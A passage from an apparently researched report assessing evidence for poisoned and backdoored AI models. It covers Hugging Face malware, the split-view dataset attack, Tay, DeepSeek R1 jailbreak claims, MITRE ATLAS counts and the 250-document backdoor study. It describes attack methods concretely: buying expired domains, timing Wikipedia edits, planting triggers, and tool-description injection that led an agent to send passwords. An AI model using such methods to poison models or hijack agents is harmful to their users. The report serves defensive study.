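For most of the other finds, it is still unknown whether the weights were altered. JFrog's scanner and MalHug look for malicious code, and neither compares a model's weights with a trusted copy. HiddenLayer's report traces the privacy-filter attack from the loader to the stolen data but does not mention the weights in the repository. Explaining the theft did not require examining them.

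The Mir2k models are harder to judge because they did answer questions. Düzgün published a tool that makes the file safer by removing the hidden program and repairing the template, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. Comparing the weights with the original developer's release might not show whether they contain a backdoor. Mir2k advertised its models as "uncensored", a label for versions modified to refuse fewer requests. Weights modified this way would differ from the original even if Mir2k had added nothing harmful. A better comparison would be with the uncensored version that Mir2k started from, if that version was trustworthy.

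These finds are evidence of malicious code payloads, loader scripts and, since November 2026, chat templates. None of the firms reported harmful behaviour stored in the weights.

### Flagged, malicious and harmful

The published counts measure different things:

| Search | Examined | Flagged at first | Judged malicious or harmful | Known about people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | About 100 models, tests included | Complaints about a star23 model |
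| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 repositories | 3,960 functions and layers | 91 models, some apparently tests | No figure |
| Look-alike names, 2025 | 1,020,755 models | 1,574 names | About 164 models | No figure |
| Düzgün, 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Not stated | 5 models | 2,428 downloads |

The number of flagged items depends mostly on how cautious the scanner is. After their first stage, Zhao and colleagues could have reported thousands of suspicious items in model files, nearly all of them harmless. Manual review greatly reduces the count, but "malicious" then usually means that the code could do damage if it ran. To estimate crime, we would also have to exclude files uploaded as tests, which requires knowing why somebody uploaded each file. We would then need to know who loaded the remaining files to estimate harm.

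The counts cannot show a trend in the hub's safety, either. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models using MalHug, which concentrated on pickle and Keras files. Düzgün found five in a much larger collection of 3.27 million repositories, and all five were GGUF files. Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan at 226,310, which gives a rate of about one in 45,000. That scan also captured the hub on a single day, so it could not include the 13 repositories that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

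### Sales pitches and reproducible evidence

Many of these reports also advertise the firm's products. JFrog's post ends by recommending a JFrog product that blocks malicious models, ReversingLabs explains how its product Spectra Assure flagged the two broken pickles, and Protect AI recommends its scanner, Guardian. A firm that sells protection benefits from a large count and an alarming title, which are also the claims outsiders find hardest to check. Düzgün's tool is open source, but the title of that post still counts downloads as victims.

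The technical findings deserve more trust. JFrog printed the code from goober2, so any programmer can confirm that it opens a reverse shell. ReversingLabs and HiddenLayer published the addresses that the malware contacted and the files' hashes, which are short codes that identify a file exactly. Someone who kept a copy of a file can use its hash to confirm that it is the one in the report. Hugging Face has taken the repositories down, so people without copies can no longer download them there. Zhao and colleagues released the malicious files they had found, so other researchers can check which were tests and which were attacks. Anyone can repeat ReversingLabs' experiment without the original models, using an old version of PickleScan and a pickle with one extra byte.

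Hugging Face's responses provide some independent support for the security firms' reports, since the company has no reason to exaggerate the amount of malware on its own site. By changing PickleScan, it acknowledged the flaw that ReversingLabs had reported. It also removed the fake privacy filter, which supports HiddenLayer's account of the repository but doesn't support any particular number of victims.

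The AI agent's malware sent what it stole back to Hugging Face, which gave JFrog an unusual chance to look for evidence of victims. JFrog found the agent's own keys there, but no data from a real victim.

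## Real cases of corrupted training

An attacker can change what a model learns without publishing one, by corrupting training that someone else carries out. They usually do this by poisoning the data. Any lasting effect will be in the weights, so if outsiders have caused weight-level harm, corrupted training is a likely place to find it.

Poisoned data does not always poison a model. The trainer has to collect the bad data and train on it, and the finished model has to behave differently as a result. In the best-known cases, the evidence that somebody planted bad data or interfered with training is much stronger than the evidence that a model learned anything from it.

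| Case | Attacker | Lasting change in the weights | Trigger | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users acting together | Unknown | None reported | Of the abusive tweets, but not of their cause |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Unknown | None reported | None reported | None cited |
| Split-view attack (staged) | Researchers | Only in models they trained themselves | None in their tests | Dataset maintainers added safeguards |
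| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern, according to the company | Unknown | None reported | None beyond the company's own account |
| Jailbreak text in DeepSeek R1, 2025 | The text's author | Claimed, from the model's answers alone | Possibly the author's online name | None |

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. In its apology, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the company said it had added filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the release. Microsoft chose Twitter because it expected Tay to improve by talking to large numbers of people.

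Within hours, Tay was posting racist abuse and denying the Holocaust. It sent more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account, less than 16 hours after the release, according to a Wikipedia article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. MITRE identifies the attackers as users of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

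According to MITRE, Tay used its conversations as training data, and the attackers filled that data with offensive language. They used "repeat after me", a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. MITRE writes that Tay then internalized the language and repeated it unprompted to innocent users.

Tay could repeat offensive text in response to "repeat after me" without having learned anything, so the claim of poisoning depends on the unprompted tweets and what caused them. Microsoft did not explain the cause in its apology, and The Next Web (2016) noted that the company had not said what the vulnerability was. PCWorld reported only that "many believe" Tay learned the phrases it repeated, whereas MITRE presents the same explanation as fact. A BBC report in the AI Incident Database took the apology to mean that Tay's views came from "nurture, not nature", but the apology gave no technical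 details.

Microsoft employees may have written some of Tay's tweets. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post noticed that Tay was giving several users almost identical replies in support of gender equality, and suggested that employees had begun to edit its output. If so, a reader can't tell from a tweet alone whether Tay had learned it or echoed it, or whether an employee had written it.

Even if Tay did learn from its users, its weights may not have changed. A chatbot can save phrases from some users and later send them to others, including abuse. Its owner could fix this by deleting the saved phrases. An offensive reply in new wording, sent to someone who had not used the "repeat after me" command, would be better evidence that the model changed than a word-for-word copy. Microsoft could settle the question by comparing the model's weights from before and after the attack, if it kept them.

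Unlike most poisoning cases, Tay involved real attackers and real victims. But there was no sign of a hidden trigger, and the abuse was obvious on the first day. If the attack did change the model's weights, it corrupted the chatbot's language generally rather than installing a backdoor.

### VirusTotal

The second ATLAS incident involves the file-checking service VirusTotal. According to MITRE, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, had code that was 74% to 98% similar, and shared the same compile time, which suggests they came from one original program. The researchers found that someone had used metame, a public tool that rewrites a program's instructions to make the file look different.

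Several antivirus vendors began to label these mutants as part of the ransomware family, although MITRE writes that most of the mutants would not run. MITRE concludes that they poisoned the data that machine learning models use to recognize the family.

The labels are weak evidence for that conclusion. They show how vendors classified the files, but not that any vendor trained a model on them. A working detector should recognize disguised ransomware, so an unaltered model could have produced the same labels. Training on the mutants could still have done damage. For example, a model might have learned to treat the traces metame leaves in a file as a sign of ransomware, and then flagged harmless programs with similar traces. MITRE doesn't report any such false alarms.

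Very little of this account can be checked. MITRE links to metame's public code, so a reader can confirm that the tool exists. But the ATLAS record cites no McAfee report, and it doesn't name the ransomware family or the vendors, or give the number of samples or a hash for looking one up. The uploader's purpose is also unknown. They may have wanted to pollute a shared collection of malware, or to test which disguises would fool antivirus programs. McAfee is a credible source for the claim that somebody uploaded the mutants, but nobody has published evidence that a model's behaviour changed.

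### The split-view attack

The third ATLAS case was staged and is much better documented. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get chosen images into the huge public datasets used to train image models.

Such datasets are often too large to distribute as files, and the images may raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, covers several hundred terabytes. Its makers published a list of five billion web addresses, each with a caption for the image there. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the images from their original websites, perhaps years after the makers compiled the list.

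In the meantime, some of the websites' owners let their domain names expire. Anyone can then buy one and put a different image at the old address. The dataset's makers saw one image and the person training a model receives another, hence the name "split-view". The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose domains whose captions already suit the attack. To make a model mistake a particular photograph for a dog, an attacker would put it at addresses whose captions mention dogs. A model trained on these pairs would tend to associate the photograph with the word "dog".

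The attack is cheap. Carlini and colleagues ranked the expired domains by how many images each supplied per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could control about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. A budget of $1,000 would buy at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller collection of faces from 2014. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

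To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests that arrived. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, and if those images made up at least half of that address's requests to those domains. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server answered every request with a "404 Not Found" error, so nobody received a poisoned image.

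"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a separate test of the effect on a model, run on the researchers' own computers. They replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The model mislabeled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time.

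MITRE credits the researchers with showing that an attacker needs to poison only 0.01% of the data. That figure comes from earlier research, and the paper's own test used a fortieth as much. Both figures apply to narrow goals, such as changing the label of one picture, so we can't use them to estimate how much data an attacker would need to poison to make a model unreliable in general. The attacks the researchers tested also had no separate trigger. They resemble a targeted edit, since the model misjudges the chosen picture whenever it is given that picture.

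MITRE correctly classifies the case as an exercise, but its wording becomes less careful towards the end. It writes in one step that an adversary "could" create poisoned data, and in the last step that models that use the dataset "are poisoned", although the only poisoned models were the ones the researchers trained.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain by comparing how the images looked. Its new owner was using it to show advertisements. A stricter comparison, which detects any change to a file, flagged two other domains. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had re-encoded the images.

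The search of LAION-400M was less conclusive because about 183 million of its images had changed by August 2022, too many to investigate individually. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This makes a large attack on the dataset less likely, but an attacker who altered 1,000 images on a few obscure domains could easily have escaped notice.

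One defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image with its address, so that the downloading software can reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted their maintainers. However, this check also rejects images that a website has merely resized, and nearly half the images in LAION-400M had changed in some way.

Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack, on text, that does not require buying anything. Many language models train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. The snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to land just before the software copies the page. Volunteers usually reverse such edits within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the false text. The researchers warned Wikipedia about this.

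### Sabotage at ByteDance

People inside a company can interfere with training more directly. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had planted malicious code in the company's AI training systems. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported rumours of up to $10 million in damage. Its full headline presents the figure as fact, but the text calls it an allegation.

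ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with training. It said rumours about the size of the losses and the involvement of 8,000 graphics processors were "seriously exaggerated". The month after that statement, it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). An internal memo accused the intern of manipulating code and making unauthorized changes to the team's training tasks, according to a Chinese newspaper cited by Reuters (Mo and Goh, 2024). TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance alleges this happened in June and July, and that the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

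It is unclear what kind of model the intern allegedly damaged. Mo and Goh describe the target as infrastructure for training large language models. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, ByteDance refers to a research project of its commercial technology team. The company denied any effect on its large models, commercial projects or online services.

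Changing the code that trains a model can change its weights, but sabotaging a model is different from planting a backdoor in it. If ByteDance is right about the motive, the aim was probably to make a project fail, and a dormant backdoor would not have helped with that. The reports describe harm to ByteDance itself. None of them describes how the affected model behaved or suggests that anyone outside the company used it.

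ByteDance's admission is fairly good evidence that somebody interfered, because the affair was embarrassing. Its other claims need more caution, because it wanted to reassure customers that its products were unaffected and stood to gain in court from a high estimate of its losses. The claims in its lawsuit are also only allegations, and the former intern did not immediately respond to Reuters. The case belongs in a list of attacks on training, but it is not an example of an outsider corrupting a model's behaviour.

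### Jailbreak text planted on the web

A 2025 claim about R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would describe something much closer to a weight-level backdoor if it were true. It concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub.

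*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a prompt that asked R1 to look into Pliny's work and then free itself in the same way. R1 dropped its restrictions, apparently without using the internet. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on the GitHub collection, and that the text had taught R1 to bypass its own safeguards when a user mentioned Pliny's jailbreaks. If they are right, an outsider's text changed the weights of a major public model, and mentioning Pliny worked much like a trigger.

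The evidence for this is thin. Figueroa and Pliny describe how DeepSeek's software collected the text, failed to filter it out and trained on it, but they inferred this whole sequence from R1's answers and did not inspect any training data. As confirmation, they cite the prompt's success and a tweet in which Figueroa had already called the case data poisoning.

There are simpler explanations. The prompt openly asked R1 to ignore its restrictions, and R1 might have complied with a similar request that did not mention Pliny. Figueroa and Pliny could have tested this by replacing the name with an invented one and running both versions many times, but they report no such comparison. Even if the name did make a difference, R1 could have learned what Pliny's jailbreaks look like from news articles and social media, without having trained on the GitHub collection.

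Figueroa and Pliny also cite a July 2024 prediction, made in an online discussion, that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models. R1's behaviour came to light about six months later. That timing fits their theory, but it also fits R1 simply being easy to jailbreak. Both authors had an interest in the result. Pliny had written the text that supposedly altered R1, and the post appeared on the site of 0DIN, a security business that advertises its scanner there.

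Some observers mistook another of Pliny's demonstrations for data poisoning. The Stack reported that Pliny had got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics by using text planted online months earlier. Pliny did not call this data poisoning, and explained that the model had found the text through its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security firm Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection. The attack left Qwen's weights unchanged and would presumably have failed with the search tool switched off.

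Simonovich added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model trained on it. This concern is realistic, especially since a later experiment planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. But the search route is easier and quicker for attackers, because they don't have to wait for a company to train a new model. Kevin Breen of the security firm Immersive Labs told The Stack that breaking into a major developer's training data would be incredibly difficult, but poisoning the outside sources a model consults would be much easier.

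Outsiders can rarely settle a claim like the one about R1, because developers keep their training data private. The security firm Truffle Security wanted to know whether language models had trained on text containing passwords and access keys. It could not examine the companies' datasets, so it searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Someone could also search the archive for Pliny's jailbreaks. Finding them would show that DeepSeek could have collected the text, but not that it did, or that the text changed how R1 behaves. To test that effect, DeepSeek would have to train a copy of the model without the jailbreaks and give both versions the same prompt.

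## Counting the cases

The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 68 case studies, and MITRE labels 18 of them as incidents. In one, somebody altered a model file. In two others, according to MITRE, somebody poisoned training data. None of the 18 describes a weight-level backdoor. That count stays at zero under any reasonable way of counting, but most of the other totals change considerably with the definition.

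### The rules

- One ATLAS record is one case, however many files or victims it covers.
- MITRE's label decides whether a case is an exercise or an incident, even where the label is doubtful, as with Clearview AI.
- An alteration counts only if somebody made it. Steps that describe what an attacker "could" do don't count.
- The purpose must be to harm or deceive the model's users, or to show how an attacker might.

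The rule about purpose excludes CS0056. In that case, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and had trained their own models on those answers. The training presumably changed the weights of the companies' models, but nobody alleges that the companies meant to harm their own users.

The count uses both the summary and the steps for cases CS0000 to CS0051, but only the summary for the sixteen later cases. A summary can leave out a change to a model. In MITRE's entry on Wood's fake company accounts, for example, the edit to Llama 2 appears only in the steps. The risk of missing a real attack this way is small, because only three of the sixteen later cases are incidents: a malicious email tool, the copying of Claude, and stolen accounts on Microsoft's cloud.

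The count covers ATLAS only. It gives no total for the AI Incident Database or AVID.

### What happened in the 18 incidents

| What happened | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody put a code payload in model files | CS0031 | 1 |
| Somebody fed bad data to a system that may have learned from it | CS0002, CS0009 | 2 |
| Outsiders got into systems used for AI, with no reported change to a model | CS0006, CS0023 | 2 |
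| Attackers tampered with software used alongside AI | CS0015, CS0047, CS0053 | 3 |
| Attackers made inputs or tools meant to fool a model | CS0004, CS0017, CS0032, CS0034, CS0043 | 5 |
| People misused a model or AI service that somebody else ran | CS0030, CS0042, CS0044, CS0056, CS0057 | 5 |

Ten of the 18 incidents are in the last two rows, where the attackers did not need to change a model. They showed it a false face, or used it through an account or a public connection. Someone searching for malware and Hugging Face could easily mistake one of these incidents, CS0044, for a poisoned-model case. It describes malware, attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28, that sent requests to a Qwen language model through Hugging Face. The model wrote the commands that the malware used to collect files from Ukrainian computers. As far as MITRE reports, it was an ordinary copy of Qwen.

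Researchers altered a model's files in five of the 50 exercises: the phone apps (CS0013), PoisonGPT (CS0019), the fake company accounts (CS0027), the chat templates (CS0064) and the reused model names (CS0065). In the split-view case (CS0025), they trained models on poisoned data. In the case of the exposed container registries (CS0028), they had only the opportunity to alter models. The remaining 43 exercises involved other kinds of attack.

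### How the total changes with the definition

"How many poisoned models are there in ATLAS?" has at least five defensible answers:

| What counts as a case | Exercises | Incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any malicious model file | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Any lasting change in how a model behaves | 5 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 7 |
| Altered weights | 3 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Altered weights with a secret trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
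| Altered weights with a secret trigger, by a real attacker | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

The file-based definition covers any component of the package, so it includes the code payloads in CS0031 and CS0065. The behaviour-based definition excludes both, because a payload need not affect the model's answers. It still includes CS0027, because Wood also edited the facts in a model. It also adds the split-view case, and might add Tay and VirusTotal.

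Those two incidents are why the counts are ranges. Nobody has shown whether Tay learned its abuse or only repeated it, or whether any antivirus vendor trained a model on the mutant files. A writer who accepts MITRE's account of both would report two real attacks that changed a model's behaviour, while one who requires proof would report none. Either count is reasonable if the writer explains the choice.

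The three exercises with altered weights are PoisonGPT, Wood's edit and the split-view attack. The split-view case is easy to miss because the ATLAS record omits that Carlini and colleagues trained their own poisoned models, which they report in their paper. A reader who counts only direct edits to an existing model would get two.

Weights can also be altered to hide malware. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes EvilModel, a 2021 method that hides malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, which barely affects the model's performance. The altered weights don't make the model behave harmfully, so such a file belongs with the code payloads. None of the 68 summaries in ATLAS describes such an attack.

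The count falls to zero once the definition requires a secret trigger, even with no condition on who the attacker was. ATLAS has no staged example of a weight-level backdoor either. Researchers have built many, starting with Gu and colleagues' digit reader and traffic-sign network, but MITRE has not made a case study of that work. In the two ATLAS exercises that have a trigger, it is in the computation graph or the chat template.

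Someone could dispute the zero for exercises. The trigger detector in the phone apps has its own learned weights, so it might count. Mithril called PoisonGPT a backdoor, and anyone who agrees would probably have to include Wood's false facts and the split-view attack's chosen pictures too. That would bring the number of exercises to four, but researchers carried out all of them, so the number of real attacks would still be zero. Tay and VirusTotal would not change that, because nobody has reported a trigger in either case.

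### Releases after July 2026

MITRE (2026) now updates ATLAS every month, so these totals may already be out of date. Anyone who quotes them should give the month and check the current file.

These counts can change quickly. MITRE created eleven of the 68 records in June and July 2026. Only one of the eleven is an incident, but two are exercises with altered model files (the chat templates and the reused names), which raised the total for malicious model files from four to six. MITRE has created 46 of the 68 records since the start of 2025, and more than half of those 46 involve prompt injection.

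A recount has to include existing records, because a revision can change a case's steps or type as well as correct its wording. On 31 July, MITRE revised at least four existing records, including ShadowRay and the split-view attack.

The July file does not include the malicious chat templates that Düzgün found on Hugging Face. If MITRE adds them as an incident, the number of real attacks with a malicious model file would rise from one to two, and the count would include at least one attack that clearly changed how a model behaves. The totals for altered weights would stay the same, because nobody has reported a change to those models' weights.

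ATLAS also doesn't include everything that was public by July. Its only incident involving malicious models on a hub is the pair of files that ReversingLabs found, although JFrog had reported about 100 models a year earlier. The catalog is a selection of instructive cases, so its totals cannot measure how often such cases occur.

### Searching by title or technique

The quickest way to find poisoned-model cases, searching the titles, is unreliable. Eleven of the 68 titles contain "poison" or "backdoor", but only six of those cases involve an altered model or poisoned training data. The other five concern a remote-control program, an email tool, a settings file for coding assistants, an add-on for an AI agent, and a tool that agents can connect to. The search also misses three cases with altered model files, because their titles use "malicious", "confusion" and "reuse" instead.

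Four of the eleven are incidents: Tay, VirusTotal, the email tool (CS0053) and SesameOp (CS0042). SesameOp is a backdoor in the ordinary security sense, not a poisoned or backdoored model. It gave an intruder control of a computer and received its commands through an OpenAI service so that the traffic would look innocent.

Reading the summaries helps, but they can also mislead. In CS0054, researchers at Invariant Labs hid instructions in a tool's description. An AI agent read the description and sent the researchers files containing passwords. MITRE's summary calls this "model poisoning", while the researchers' title calls it "tool poisoning". The researchers' term is more accurate because they changed the text the model read, not the model itself.

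Another method is to filter the data file by technique. This is quick, but a link to a technique doesn't mean that anyone used it. Three cases are linked to Poison AI Model, including the container registries, where nobody poisoned anything. The same problem affects incidents. MITRE links ShadowRay to the technique for compromising a victim's supply of models because stolen Hugging Face keys "could allow" an attacker to replace the models. It links Clearview AI to the technique for damaging a model's reliability because future versions of the app "could have been compromised". A filter would count both as real attacks on models.

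A more reliable method is to use the links only to list candidates, then read each step and discard those that describe something that could happen rather than something that did. For ATLAS, this takes an afternoon at most.

### One event, several entries

Adding up totals from different catalogs can also count the same incident more than once. A survey that counted entries in ATLAS, the AI Incident Database, AVID and OWASP's list could find four poisoning cases that were all about Tay.

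Some of these duplicates are easy to remove. At least four ATLAS records link to an entry in the AI Incident Database. Of those four, only Tay might involve a changed model. Two entries without a link may still describe the same event. Matching entries by the original report, the date and the people involved is safer than matching by title, because titles vary so much between catalogs.

The 100 models JFrog found in its hub search and the 91 Zhao and colleagues found in theirs both include uploads from the account star23, so adding the two totals would probably count some files twice. Both totals also count models, whereas ATLAS counts cases, so CS0031, which covers two model files, counts once.

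### Exercises and malware described as real backdoors

Other totals are too high because someone described a case loosely and later writers repeated the description. MITRE itself has described cases loosely. In November 2023, it announced an update to ATLAS based on "case studies from incidents users or security researchers discovered" (MITRE, 2023) and gave three examples: PoisonGPT, MathGPT and a leak of private conversations through ChatGPT plugins. The July 2026 file labels all three as exercises, so a journalist who relied on the announcement would have reported three incidents that the catalog doesn't classify as incidents.

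The announcement does describe PoisonGPT as a demonstration, and it says that ATLAS draws on both real attacks and "realistic demonstrations", so a careful reader could have worked out what had happened. "Incident" is also a loose word in security. MITRE still uses it in the summary of the MathGPT case, a few lines above the label "Exercise".

The term "real-world" causes similar confusion. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide from a cybersecurity training company, describes the catalog as having "57 real-world case studies", which matches its count before June. MITRE labels 17 of those cases as incidents and 40 as exercises. Many of the exercises targeted real products, so the phrase is defensible, but most readers would take it to mean 57 real attacks.

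Verma and Patel's Trend Micro article shows how malware can come to be treated as evidence of hidden triggers. In their opening summary, they explain that backdoored models contain malicious behaviour as "statistical triggers", which makes them almost invisible to code review. In the next sentence, they write that "real-world incidents" on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub have highlighted the risk. A reader would expect the article to describe at least one real model with a hidden trigger.

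Its table of case studies has four rows, and none of them involves a poisoned model. One row covers code payloads that JFrog found on Hugging Face, another covers a malicious software package that reached PyTorch users, and a third covers prompt injection. The fourth is CS0028, which covers container registries. Verma and Patel write that attackers' exploitation of the registries led to "backdoored models being distributed through trusted channels", but the ATLAS record describes only what an attacker could have done.

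Trend Micro's table cites MITRE ATLAS as the source for CS0028, but the case is Trend Micro's own research. The ATLAS record lists a Trend Micro team as having carried out the exercise, and three of its four references are Trend Micro articles. The citation is therefore not independent confirmation, and the table presents the case as more serious than the ATLAS record does.

Elsewhere the article is more careful. It has a separate category for malicious code that runs when a model loads, and explains that such attacks do not target the model's logic. It also lists the stop-sign backdoor by Gu and colleagues under "Notable demonstrations", apart from the case studies. Verma and Patel evidently know the difference between a payload and a trigger, but they use "backdoor" for both. As a result, evidence of the more common payload attacks appears to support a claim about the rare attacks that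 use triggers.

The same thing happens with a statistic. Shortly after explaining that backdoors lie dormant until a trigger appears, the article cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million Hugging Face models, or about one in 2,500. That figure covers only code, so it doesn't estimate how many models have a trigger in their weights.

Exaggeration can also occur within a single record. In July 2025, somebody added malicious code to Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. The code was meant to start an AI agent with a prompt telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. MITRE's summary quotes Amazon's statement that the code failed to run because of a syntax error. But in one of the steps below the summary, MITRE writes that the prompt "caused" the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Anyone who copied that step into a list of attacks would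 be reporting damage that, according to Amazon, never occurred.

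## What the absence of weight-level cases shows

No incident in the July 2026 release of ATLAS describes a weight-level backdoor. The two main explanations are that real attackers may not plant them, because other attacks are easier and pay better, and that they may have planted some that nobody has noticed. Both could be true, since a few patient attackers could be hiding backdoors while the rest use easier methods, such as stealing passwords.

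### Why attackers might not bother

An attacker can gain quickly from a code payload. The fake privacy filter on Hugging Face ran a password stealer as soon as a Windows user started its script, and the attacker did not need to know why the victim wanted the model. Gaining from a weight-level backdoor takes more steps. Somebody has to choose the altered model and build it into a working system. The attacker then has to find that system, get the trigger into its input and profit from what the model does. If the model only summarizes documents for one office, the attacker may gain nothing even when the backdoor works.

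The technical work is not the main obstacle to poisoning a model's weights. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in 45 language models to test a scanner for Microsoft, using no more than about 7,000 training examples for each. But editing a chat template is an easier way to add a trigger because it requires no training. The malicious templates that Düzgün found in November 2026 suggest that some attackers have chosen this method.

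Attackers also seem to prefer simple methods against other machine learning systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these methods with the sophisticated ones that researchers study. The gradients in the title measure how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, and researchers use them to build inputs that fool the model. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved computing gradients.

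*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a security company that detects phishing websites with deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that were decades old. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 such pages. The researchers also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, in which the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

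This is good evidence about phishing, but it applies only indirectly to backdoors, because these attackers changed the inputs to someone else's model. The sample also included only pages that had made the detector uncertain, so a page that fooled it completely would not have appeared. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

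Industry surveys suggest that attacks on models were uncommon, at least before companies widely adopted language models. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had seen somebody get around an AI system, but only five described a threat specific to machine learning. Three of the five described inputs that fooled a model, and two described poisoning. In one poisoning case, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The other respondent mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs", and neither described a trigger.

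Of the other 19 people, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, 2024) later collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from not following good security and privacy practices.

The researchers recruited the 139 participants through personal contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. Fewer than a third said they knew about attacks on machine learning. Those who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work most often explained that outsiders could not reach their training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) similarly attributes industry's low level of concern to companies giving outsiders little access to their models, which leaves attackers few opportunities.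 Limited access is reassuring for a company that trains its own model on its own data, but a model downloaded from a stranger may already be poisoned.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

Poisoning a developer's training data is another way to plant a backdoor. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much text this would take. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

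Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

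The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is much higher for gibberish than for normal prose. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training. It did not succeed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

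The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack.

A model that writes gibberish on command is of little use to a criminal, except perhaps to disrupt a service. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. It is not known whether a more profitable behaviour, such as making an AI agent take a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more documents. The fine-tuning experiment planted a more dangerous behaviour, but an outsider would probably find it harder to get text into a fine-tuning dataset than onto the web.

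The backdoor also might not last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker's text would have to get past the developer's filters. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

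These results weaken the argument that backdoors take too many resources to plant, because almost anyone can put 250 pages on the web. They provide little evidence that planting one would be worth the effort to an attacker.

### Why nobody might notice

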